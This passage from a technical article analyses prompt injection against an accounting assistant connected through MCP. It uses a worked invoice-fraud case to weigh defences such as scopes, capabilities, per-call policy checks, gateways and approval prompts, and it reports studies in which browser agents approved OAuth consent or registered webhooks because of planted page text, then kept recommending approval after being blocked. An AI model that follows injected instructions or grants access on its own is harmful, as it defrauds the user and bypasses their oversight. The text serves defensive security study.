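The revision also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, which lets clients register themselves with an authorization server. Its replacement identifies each client by a web address, and the authorization server fetches the client's details from that address. The `client_id` in Dana's token is one of these addresses. The old method remains available for compatibility, and the project's new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

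Much of what matters for the injected call is optional in the Model Context Protocol specification or outside it. Authorization is optional, and even for servers that use HTTP, following the authorization rules is recommended rather than required. The accounting vendor decides which scopes exist and how broad they are. The protocol recommends that a server list the necessary scopes when it first refuses a host that has no token. If the server doesn't, the host requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the accounting vendor put both of its scopes there, so Dana's token has both.

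The specification lets a server work out the required scopes from a call's arguments. The vendor isn't obliged to use this option, but it could demand a separate scope whenever `update_supplier` contains a `bank_account`. Dana could then correct suppliers' phone numbers through the assistant without giving it access to their bank details.

The core authorization specification does not list RFC 9396 or RFC 9449 among its standards, although optional extensions can add mechanisms. The authorization rules also do not require anyone to establish that the user asked for a call, so a server could follow all of them and still accept the update to Halden's record.

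### Would narrower scopes be enough?

Dana's token was too broad for this run. Summarising invoices requires only `invoices.read`, and with that scope alone, the accounting system would have rejected the update whatever the invoice contained. Removing scopes that nobody needs is probably the easiest protection available to Dana's company.

There is experimental support for it. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates the model's choice of a harmful request from the service's execution of it. A request *q* consists of an action, a resource and arguments. With each factor equal to 1 if true and 0 if false:

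harm = (*q* is outside the task's authority) × (the service executes *q*)

Better training reduces the first factor, and authorization can affect only the second. To measure the second alone, Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each one, a model read an injection and wrote its next request. The test software saved that request and submitted identical copies under four authorization conditions, resetting the simulated application each time, so differences between the conditions could not come from variation in the model's output.

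The five models were small enough to run on a single computer. With a broad token, the service executed a harmful request after 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model, or 1,649 times in total. It executed none when the token was limited to the actions and resources the task needed. Adding DPoP or an external policy engine could not lower that number, and no condition blocked a permitted request. In a smaller test on six AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad authority and 0 of 24 with limited authority.

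However, the design almost guarantees the zero. For each scenario, the researcher wrote a single list of permitted actions and resources that determined both which requests were harmful and which ones the limited token allowed, so any service that enforced it correctly would score zero. The result shows that authorization can contain a compromised model, but not how anyone would produce the right list for Dana's next request. Hagverdiyev claims containment only for attacks that need an action or resource that the user's task does not.

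Suppose Brook Street Couriers, supplier 5120, really has changed banks. Dana confirms the new account by phone and asks the assistant to update the courier's record before summarising the invoices. Her request now needs `suppliers.write`, and so does the attack in Halden's invoice. The vendor could narrow the token further, to Brook Street's record alone. That would block the attack on Halden, but an attacker with access to Brook Street's mailbox could try to replace the account number in the update Dana requested.

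| | Dana's update | Attack through Halden's invoice | Attack through Brook Street's invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | `update_supplier` | `update_supplier` | `update_supplier` |
| Supplier | 5120 | 4471 | 5120 |
| Bank account | 0007714420 | 0005559034 | 0005559034 |
| Scope for all supplier records | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Scope for Brook Street's record only | Passes | Fails | Passes |

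Dana's update and the attack through Brook Street's invoice differ only in the account number. To allow one and block the other, a scope would have to contain that number, and Dana would have to approve a new scope for every change. Such a scope would effectively be a rich authorization request or a per-call check on arguments, rather than a name for a class of operations.

Another problem is that Dana approved her scopes in August, before she or the host knew what she would ask for in October. A scope narrow enough for one task will be wrong for the next. Task-scoped authorization is meant to solve this by issuing authority for each request, but it must still deal with argument values.

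### When the agent gives the consent

Step-up and rich authorization requests both assume that a person presses the approval button. A browser agent weakens that assumption because it works in a browser where the user is already signed in, and it can open a consent screen and click the button itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether text on a web page could make an agent do this.

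He built agents on an open-source browser framework, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and ran them against his own test server in June 2026. In the first scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page describes the export as blocked until someone clears an "access review", and recommends the default positive option. The linked page, on a separate site, is a consent screen for an outside program requesting access to the user's account, and its only button is "Approve access".

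In the second scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note in the guide gives a webhook address, a URL to which the service will send the account's billing events from then on.

| Condition | Runs | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack, no defence | 73 | The agent completed the action in all 73 |
| Same tasks with a harmless note | 92 | The agent never sent the request |
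| Consent attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, with a warning in its instructions | 10 | The agent completed the approval in 7 |
| Attack, with a check at the service | 70 | The agent sent the request in all 70, and the service rejected every one |
| Task that names the action, with the same check | 73 | The agent completed the action in all 73 |

The warning stated that only the user's task could authorise a grant and that page text was untrusted. Its failure rate was measured over ten runs, so the 95% interval is wide, from 35% to 93%. With the same warning, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, which used the words "OAuth consent" and marked the note as untrusted in the page's code. Tests on pages with such labels can therefore make a defence look much better than it is.

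For the check at the service, the server received a list before each run and rejected anything not on it. The list contained what the user's task had named, either the program and the account or the webhook address. The agents were no harder to mislead than before, and some tried again after a rejection, which brought the total to 103 requests in the 70 runs. In another test, the task named one account and the page named a different account with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the page's account in all 5 of its runs, while GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch in all 8 of its runs and did not try to approve access.

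In 49 of the 53 blocked consent runs, the agent's final answer still recommended approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed this advice would complete the attack with their own click.

The 73 out of 73 result comes from one direct, clearly visible note per scenario, so it is not a general success rate. On the labelled pages, a vaguer note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of 10 with GPT-5.4. The server required no login or second confirmation, and it always received a correct list of what the task allowed. It is also debatable whether the 20 webhook runs were unauthorised, because a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks in a guide has arguably adopted the guide's contents. Hossen counts the registration as unauthorised because the user never chose the address. The 53 consent runs don't have this problem, because the user asked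 only for a summary.

If Dana's assistant could also operate her browser, an approval screen in that browser would be poor evidence that she had approved anything. Confirmation on her phone would be stronger evidence, as long as the assistant could not access it. Hossen did not test a second device.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Programs misused borrowed authority long before OAuth. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records.

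A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file. The output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to that file. The compiler held authority from the operators for the statistics and from the customer for the output, but it had no way to state which it meant to use. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Checking file names didn't work well either, because new sensitive files kept appearing and some requests to write in the directory were legitimate.

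In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro use the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through, so nobody has to choose a key. The compiler asked to open a file, and the system checked whether any of the compiler's permissions allowed it.

Hardy's remedy is capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there, because knowing the file's name would no longer be enough. A private sharing link to an online document works roughly this way.

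The parts of the story correspond closely to Dana's case:

| Part | Tymshare | Dana's company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deputy | The compiler | The assistant |
| Its authority | Permission to write in its directory | An access token with `suppliers.write` |
| Purpose of that authority | Recording statistics | Edits that Dana requests |
| Party without authority | The customer | The attacker in Halden's mailbox |
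| What that party supplies | The name of the billing file | The instruction, supplier and account number |
| Check that passes | The operating system's permission check | The accounting system's five checks |

A bearer token is like a capability in that whoever holds it can use it. But Dana's token covers all supplier records, and the record's number arrives separately, in text. The host also attaches the token automatically to every call to the accounting system, so for the model the authority is ambient.

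The host could use capabilities instead. For the invoice summary, it would give the model references that permit only reading the week's three invoices. The attacker could still write "supplier 4471" in an invoice, but the model could not use that number to open the supplier record, and the attacker has no reference to include instead. This would stop the injected update even if the model did not recognise the attack.

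But the comparison with the compiler fails in two ways. Tymshare's customer filled in a field that the compiler was meant to accept, and the compiler did what its code specified. The attacker in Dana's case supplies both the action and its target, through a document that was not meant to give instructions. The remedy also depends on the deputy using each capability for its proper purpose. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority does not guarantee this, since a program can still use the wrong capability. A programmer can fix a compiler that makes this mistake, but a language model may choose differently each time, and the attacker's text can influence its choice.

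In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a model. That seems right about the model, but it is too pessimistic about actions that the surrounding software makes impossible, and the article itself recommends such limits. In the summary task, even a thoroughly confused model has no way to edit a supplier. In the Brook Street task, the model must have a capability for the courier's record, and that capability cannot prevent it from writing the wrong account number there.

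### The MCP flaw with the same name

MCP's documentation also uses "confused deputy" for a flaw that involves no model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes it in proxy servers, which are tool servers that connect many hosts to another company's interface. The attack needs a proxy that uses one fixed client identifier with the other company's authorization server but lets any host register with the proxy itself. It works as follows:

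1. A user connects through the proxy and approves access. The authorization server sets a browser cookie that remembers the approval for the proxy's identifier.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, giving a return address that the attacker controls, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks the link. The authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends a one-time code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then act as the user.

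To prevent this attack, the proxy must obtain the user's consent for each client before contacting the authorization server, and accept only the exact return address that the client registered. Dynamic Client Registration is deprecated, but the attack still applies to some proxies, according to Model Context Protocol.

Both flaws can fairly be called confused deputy problems, because each involves a program with more authority than the attacker has. But the proxy attack tricks the authorization system into giving the attacker a token, while the attacker in Dana's case never receives one. Dana approved the correct client on a genuine consent screen, and even a fully repaired proxy would forward the update to Halden's record like any other call. When a vendor claims to have fixed a confused deputy vulnerability in an MCP product, a customer should ask which of the two flaws it means.

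## Policy checks on each call by route, role and argument

The update to Halden's record passed the accounting system's five checks because none tested what the call would change. A per-call check applies policy to a single call and its argument values before the call runs. Such a check could block the update because it sets a bank account, even if nothing in the system detected the attacker's paragraph.

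### Tools, routes and values

Dana's company can control which tools the assistant sees, which routes it may call and which argument values it may pass. A route is an operation, identified by tool name, HTTP method and resource path. When the model calls `update_supplier` for Halden, the tool server turns this into `PATCH /suppliers/4471`.

| Control | Question | Answer for the injected call |
| --- | --- | --- |
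| Tool exposure | May the assistant see `update_supplier`? | Yes, the tool server listed it |
| Route permission | May this role call `PATCH /suppliers/{id}`? | Yes, Dana's role lets her edit suppliers |
| Argument check | May this call set Halden's account to `0005559034`? | Nothing in Dana's setup decides this |

Tool exposure is the easiest of these to change. If the company removed `update_supplier` from the assistant's list, the model would have little reason to call it. But a model can write any tool name, including one it found in an attacker's text, so the software that executes calls must also reject names that aren't on the list. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that hiding a tool is not enough if it can still be called.

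A route check can distinguish reading an invoice from editing a supplier. Under MCP, all calls share one address, so the check has to use the tool name. It cannot distinguish a change of phone number from a change of bank account, because both edits use `update_supplier`. The vendor could fix this by offering a separate tool for bank details, which the company could then withhold from the assistant.

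The tool's input schema doesn't answer the question about values either, since the attacker's account number has the right format.

### Why Dana's role is not enough

Dana's role lets her change bank details because suppliers sometimes change banks. The company relies on her to phone the supplier first, but the role doesn't record that condition. If the assistant simply inherits her role, it can change the details without phoning. Millstone and colleagues describe the general problem as an agent inheriting a person's access but not the way the person normally uses it.

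Surapani and colleagues consider role membership too coarse for decisions on individual calls. A "support assistant" role covers permissions that should vary with the customer and the state of the ticket. A policy can use these attributes, but they have to come from a reliable source. If the model labels a call "verified bank change", the policy is relying on the component it is supposed to control.

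The assistant's effective permission is therefore the set of calls that four separate limits all permit:

effective permission = token scope ∩ user's role ∩ assistant's role ∩ contextual policy

- **Token scope** is what Dana approved for the host in August, including every edit to supplier records.
- **User's role** is what the accounting system lets Dana do.
- **Assistant's role** is what the company lets this assistant do for anyone. Here it covers reading invoices, correcting suppliers' contact details and sending mail.
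- **Contextual policy** sets conditions on the particular call, such as its recipient, its amount or the current state of the record.

With an intersection, the assistant can do only what both Dana's permissions and the company's limits on the assistant allow. Millstone and colleagues use a similar structure. The owner of the data sets a maximum, each agent's policy can only narrow it, and the credential limits what can run. They prove that a restriction on the agent never widens the owner's maximum, provided that the agent can't choose its own identity and every call passes through the check. The proof doesn't cover whether the owner chose a sensible maximum.

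Some calls need a third outcome besides allow and deny, which is to ask the user. The rule can easily be extended so that each limit returns deny, ask or allow, and the most restrictive result applies.

### A policy for Dana's assistant

The company writes the following policy. Dana's mail token permits sending, and she may send mail to anyone.

| Call | Token scope | Dana's role | Assistant's role | Contextual policy | Result |
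| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read an invoice | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Change a supplier's phone number | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask | Ask Dana |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Send mail inside the company | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Send mail outside the company | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask | Ask Dana |
| Delete an invoice | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

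Even a phone number is sensitive, because the company uses it to verify new bank details. An attacker who changed Halden's number first could later answer the verification call. Mail counts as internal only if every recipient is inside the company, including blind-copied recipients and members of mailing lists.

In a simple notation, the accounting part of the policy could look like this:

```yaml
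assistant_role: invoice-assistant
tools:
  list_invoices:
    arguments: [from, to]
    decision: allow
  get_invoice:
    arguments: [invoice_id]
    decision: allow
  update_supplier:
    arguments: [supplier_id, phone]
    decision: ask
default: deny
```

The file lists the arguments each tool may receive, and `bank_account` is not among them. This is safer than banning `bank_account` by name, which would let through an `iban` argument if the vendor later added one. The list would block that argument until someone reviewed it.

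When the model writes the injected call, the token scope and Dana's role both permit it, but the assistant's role does not, so the policy check denies it. The enforcement point returns an error to the model and sends nothing to the accounting system. The model can still summarise the three invoices, and on 16 October the company pays Halden's real account.

But the model might tell Dana that Halden's record still needs updating, as most of Hossen's agents did after a blocked approval. The host should therefore show its own notice that it blocked a bank-detail change during an invoice summary. The error sent to the model can give less detail. In Millstone and colleagues' system, the agent learns only that the call failed, which makes the policy harder to probe.

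The same rule blocks the Brook Street update. This is a false denial, since Dana asked for that change and had already confirmed it by phone. She has to enter the number in the accounting system herself. Suppliers rarely change banks, so this adds little work for her company, but a business that registers suppliers all day might find the rule unworkable.

SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, suggests a compromise: the assistant can only draft a high-impact change, and a separate tool commits it. Kale makes human approval of the commit optional and relies on a check that the draft exists and is recent. That seems too weak if the model can call both tools, because an injection could make it draft the change and then commit it. For Dana, the commit would have to happen somewhere the assistant can't reach, such as a screen in the accounting system.

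### What agent frameworks check by default

Many companies build assistants on an agent framework, a library that runs the cycle of model output and tool calls. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three of these frameworks. He read specific commits of their public source code, looking for a deterministic check that examines a call's actual argument values before the tool runs and blocks the call if the values fail the check or the check itself breaks.

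| Stack | Version audited | What it does with a call by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph | Commits `00ad96c` and `bdb323e` | Finds the tool by name, usually validates the input's shape, and runs it |
| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23, commit `520aa4e` | Finds the tool by name and passes it the model's arguments |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits `0b4961f` and `f54c9e6` | Applies a list of permitted actions and the API key's limits, then forwards values such as the amount and customer |

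All three limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks argument values by default. LangChain developers can add middleware that requires human approval before a call, and LlamaIndex tool developers can build in a similar step. LangChain's callbacks, which report events during a run, don't count as a check because they can't reliably block a call.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed model output that called a tool to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The framework ran the tool, and the simulated payment system recorded the new account. A companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result.

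These defaults are more defensible than they may sound, because a general-purpose library can't know which accounts a company trusts. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the three, and he didn't examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may run further checks. The risk is that a developer will mistake a restricted tool list and a valid schema for authorization and add no other checks.

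*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from twelve attack experiments on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. Frameworks that supported restrictions or approvals did not necessarily enforce them automatically, but explicitly configured controls did stop specific operations. All the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, so they provide little evidence of how often a current model would attempt the calls.

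In one of their attacks, an agent validates a path to a harmless file, and the attacker redirects that path to a private file before the agent reads it. The equivalent for Dana would be checking one version of a call and executing another. The enforcement point therefore has to forward exactly the call it checked.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and the tools. It takes a proposed call, some trusted context and a policy, and returns allow or deny without using a model. A call must get through these stages:

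1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool. (This has nothing to do with OAuth scopes.)
2. **Authorization.** Each argument that the policy restricts must have a value from its list of permitted values.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require a key that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The key must come from the trusted context, which makes it harder for a model stuck in a loop to pay the same bill twice.
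5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that passed every earlier stage, and treats any error as a denial.

If the policy listed Halden's existing account as the only permitted value of `bank_account`, the injected call would fail authorization. The attacker's text can change the account number in the call, but not the list, because the operator writes the policy where the model can't change it. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and rules out using model output in any part of the policy, even when someone drafts the policy in advance.

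His tests produced no bypasses and no false denials:

| Test | Calls | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written bypass attempts | 48 | 0 allowed |
| Unauthorised attempts in a 40-iteration adaptive run | 29 | 0 allowed |
| Benign calls written by two models | 10 | 0 denied |

The hand-written attempts included look-alike letters, invisible characters, wrong data types and misspelt tool names. In the adaptive run, the model GLM-5.2 received ScopeGate's reason for each denial and tried again. Of the other eleven iterations, nine produced malformed output and two produced permitted calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

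The hand-written suite also exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, showing that a deterministic check can still be wrong. Computers represent some invalid results as NaN, "not a number", and any comparison of size with NaN is false. A rule that denies amounts greater than 1,000 therefore allows NaN. The corrected rule allows an amount only if it is finite and within range, which excludes NaN.

The tests are small, and the same person wrote the policy, the program and most of the attacks. None of the 10 benign calls was denied, but the true false-denial rate could still be as high as about 26% (the one-sided 95% upper limit, if the calls were a random sample). ScopeGate handled all the attack calls in these tests, but a different attacker might find another problematic value like NaN.

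Hand-written lists work well for payments to known accounts, but a genuine change of bank always introduces an account that isn't on the list. Someone could phone Brook Street for the new account number and add it to the list before the assistant makes the update. That would block the attacker's number and allow the right one, but typing the number into the list takes about as much work as typing it into the supplier record.

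### Text that no allowlist covers

Many arguments have no sensible list of permitted values. Suppose the attacker uses the paragraph in Halden's invoice to request an email instead of a record change. The model emails one of Dana's colleagues: "Halden has changed banks. Please update supplier 4471 to account 0005559034." The decision table allows the call because the recipient is inside the company, and the colleague receives a believable request from Dana's real address.

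The authorization stage of the published ScopeGate algorithm checks only the arguments that the policy restricts, so an unrestricted message body would pass. The company could search messages for account numbers, but an attacker can spell the digits out in words. Millstone and colleagues therefore describe their own pattern matching on free text as best effort. In four of their trials, an agent's answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received but had worked out from a person's name and the company's usual format.

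A tighter policy would have the assistant ask Dana before it writes to anyone who can edit supplier records. This closes the gap, but Dana would see more prompts, and the colleague should still phone Halden before making the change. An alternative is to track where the account number came from, so that text from an invoice can't reach a sensitive message unnoticed.

### Where to enforce the policy

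The company could run the same policy in the host, in a gateway or in the resource server. A gateway is a proxy that carries tool calls from many hosts to many tool servers.

| Place | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What can go around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host | Dana's request, the conversation and each call | The current supplier record and calls from other hosts | Another program with a valid token, or a setting that turns the check off |
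| Gateway | Tool names, arguments and token details from every connected host | Dana's request, unless the host forwards it | A direct connection to the tool server |
| Resource server | The token, Dana's role, and the old and new values of the record | Dana's request and the documents the model read | An agent in Dana's signed-in browser, whose actions look like hers |

According to Surapani and colleagues, a check near the model has more context about the task, but a check near the data is harder to bypass.

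A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. In the design of *Mandato* (2026), tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's verified identity, so an agent can't connect to them directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a separate policy engine. The design repeats some limits at the server behind the gateway, because nothing can bypass that server. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also adds the gateway to the application's own authorization rather than replacing it.

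For Dana's company, the ban on bank changes belongs in the accounting system if the vendor supports it. Her token contains the host's `client_id`, so the system can apply a stricter rule to the assistant than to Dana in her browser. Until the vendor offers such a rule, the next best place for the ban is a gateway that the assistant can't bypass. The questions to Dana belong in the host, which can show them beside her request.

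Policies also need maintenance because vendors add and change tools. Under ScopeGate's default deny, a new tool doesn't work until someone writes a rule for it. *AEGIS* (2026), another gateway design, instead lets calls to tools it has not yet analysed bypass its policy. That causes fewer interruptions, but it leaves the tools the company knows least about unchecked. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* stores a hash of each tool's description when someone approves it, and blocks or quarantines the server if the description later changes.

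A model could do some of this work by sorting tools into categories. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 120 tools that people had already labelled. In simulations where a rule banned one type of action, using the model's labels let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Yan concludes that the labels aren't reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own. They may still help a person draft a policy, although Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy would rule this out too.

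### A test at the tool boundary

The August 2026 paper by Millstone and colleagues contains the largest experiment discussed here on enforcement outside the model. Their proxy holds the credential and checks each call before it reaches the application. It can allow the call, deny it or hold it for an outside decision. It can also narrow a query, or remove records and fields from the response before the response reaches the model.

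They tested it with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business applications. Different combinations of models and protections gave 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect.

| Outcome across the four models | Six written rules in the prompt | The same rules plus the proxy |
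| --- | --- | --- |
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Model fulfilled the task | 79.1% | 60.9% |

Most of the headline improvement was in data exposure. Forbidden changes, the failures closest to Dana's case, fell from 5.5% to none. With each group of related tasks weighted equally, failures fell by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

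The drop in completed tasks doesn't measure false denials, because the policy was meant to deny ten of the tasks and hold two more for approval. An agent that completed any of those twelve had done something forbidden. Only five tasks should have passed through the proxy unchanged. Agents with the proxy succeeded in 90.0% of trials on those five, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

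The comparison also favours the proxy in some ways. Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the system. They chose tasks in which the policy should usually intervene. The policies fitted the simulated applications, but a real company would have to write and maintain its own. The test did not cover what happens after a person approves a held call.

### When the answer is "ask"

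The decision table sends two kinds of call to Dana, and she has already switched off approval prompts once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking. To test this, the company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command.

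Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Even so, habit or fatigue probably contributed to the decline over a session.

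People who don't work in software also approve actions they never requested. Yan showed 113 such people a simulated day in which an assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action accepted 40% of the extra actions and 94% of the necessary ones, so they were paying some attention.

Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the extra actions when prompted. The groups didn't see the same set of prompts, so the rules may not have caused the higher rate. The study had no attacker, and some extra actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, may have seemed helpful. But "ask" gave much less protection than its place between "allow" and "never" suggests, and Yan warns against treating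 it as a neutral compromise.

This evidence supports denying bank changes outright. A prompt would stop the injected update only if Dana read it carefully, perhaps after approving dozens of harmless ones. For the calls that remain, the company can make prompts rarer and more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises prompts like "Allow this action?" because they leave the user guessing. Surapani and colleagues would show the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, and let the user edit or narrow the action. Dana's prompt could read:

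> Change Halden Packaging's phone number from 555-0142 to 555-0199? You asked for a summary of this week's invoices. The company uses this number to verify bank details.

The host should build this text from the call and the supplier record. If the model wrote the explanation, the attacker could influence it.

Narrower permanent approvals can reduce the number of prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 study participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. The system tested in that study limits a permanent approval to a boundary, such as one folder instead of every file. Dana could permanently allow mail to the company's outside accountant and still approve each message to anyone else.

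An approval must also control what runs. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which a user selects "Reject" and the workflow sends the command anyway. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), one approval can lead to several executions when an agent retries or resumes after a crash. Preventing this required a permanent count of how many times each approval had been used. If Dana approves an email to Halden, that approval should cover one email, with the recipients and text she saw.

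## Limiting authority to the task and to trusted sources

On Monday 5 October, Dana phones Brook Street Couriers, confirms its new bank account and tells the assistant, "Set supplier 5120's bank account to 0007714420." On Tuesday she asks only for a summary of new invoices, but the courier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the account with the attacker's. On both days the model writes a call to `update_supplier` for supplier 5120 with a well-formed account number. The company's fixed policy denies both calls, and would allow both if the company relaxed it to permit bank changes.

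To tell the two days apart, a check needs information that the call doesn't contain. This could be what Dana asked for, or where the instruction and the account number came from.

### Deriving permissions from the request

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth, in which the user's request is itself the authorization. OAuth scopes cover what they call operators, such as "transfer money". PAuth covers whole operations, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". It works as follows:

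1. The user signs the text of the request, so the assistant can't alter it.
2. A proxy sends the signed text, with the definitions of all the connected tools, to every tool server.
3. Each server's own language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody runs this program.
4. Ordinary code extracts from the program the calls that this server should expect, with a value or formula for each argument and any conditions. Sharma and colleagues call the description of each expected call a slice.
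5. When a call arrives, the server compares it with the slices. It runs a call that matches, and asks the user about one that doesn't.

On Monday, the accounting system derives one slice, `update_supplier("5120", bank_account="0007714420")`, and the model's call matches it. On Tuesday, the program only reads invoices. The accounting system has no slice for `update_supplier`, so it asks Dana whether she wants to change the courier's account.

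Some requests depend on values that nobody knows yet. Suppose a user writes, "If my card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my bank account." The bank's slice then contains a formula:

amount = balance ÷ 4, provided that balance > 1,000

The card company returns the $1,200 balance in a signed record, called an "envelope", that also identifies the call that produced it. The assistant passes the envelope to the bank, which checks the signature and calculates a payment of $300. The bank accepts a payment of exactly that amount but would query one of $301. No OAuth scope can express this limit, and a rich authorization request would need the amount in advance.

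The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 wrong calls that changed a value, used an unneeded tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. In their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without prompting the user. All 100 did so after the researchers rewrote the unclear ones to state every value.

"Stopped" here means that the server asked the user, so the final safeguard is still an approval prompt, although it appears less often and shows the exact call. The researchers also wrote the wrong calls themselves, and a server that compares exact values will reject those calls whenever its slices are correct. GPT-4.1's results are more informative, because it produced correct slices for all 100 rewritten tasks, as two of the researchers confirmed by hand, though most of those tasks were clear and self-contained. Dana's summary fits less well, because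 the restricted Python has no loops and the number of invoices in a week isn't known in advance.

### Matching tools to the task

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) puts the decision in the authorization server instead. A trusted proxy sends the server the user's prompt and the assistant's request for scopes. A model at the server then uses the prompt and each requested tool's description to judge whether the tool suits the task. The server issues a token for the approved tools only. Existing resource servers could enforce this token because it contains ordinary scopes.

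Researchers at Cisco generated tasks from the tools of 12 real MCP servers. They paired each task with requests for the right tools and for wrong ones, and used GPT-4o as the judge.

| Tools needed | Accuracy | Precision (share of approvals that were right) | Recall (share of needed tools approved) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

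These errors accumulate, because a task fails if the token lacks any tool it needs. When El Helou and colleagues combined the decisions for each three-tool task, the rate of wrongly withheld access reached 0.78. The judge did better on a public dataset whose tasks spell out their steps, with a recall of 0.86 for three tools. The researchers picked all the wrong requests at random, from either the same server or another, and left requests chosen by an adversary to future work.

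The bigger problem for Dana is that this method checks tools but not argument values. Monday's token would permit `update_supplier` with any account number, so an attacker who swapped the number during Monday's task would succeed. *CAPMAS* (2026) predicts the necessary tools with a small text-matching model that takes little compute to retrain, and cuts 3,176 tools to at most 10. This stage doesn't check argument values either, though later steps can narrow the token.

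A task may not have a single minimum set of permissions to predict. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's interface to its office software, where either of two permissions is enough for one task and neither contains the other. Microsoft rates them as equally powerful. Each grants some access the task doesn't need, so whoever derives the minimum has to choose which unneeded access to allow.

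### Can injected text reach that step?

In PAuth, the model that derives the permissions reads Dana's request and the tool definitions but no invoices, so the paragraph in Brook Street's invoice can't influence it. El Helou and colleagues' judge is similarly shielded from the invoice. Both still read tool descriptions, where a hostile tool server could plant instructions, and both treat anything Dana pastes into her request as trusted.

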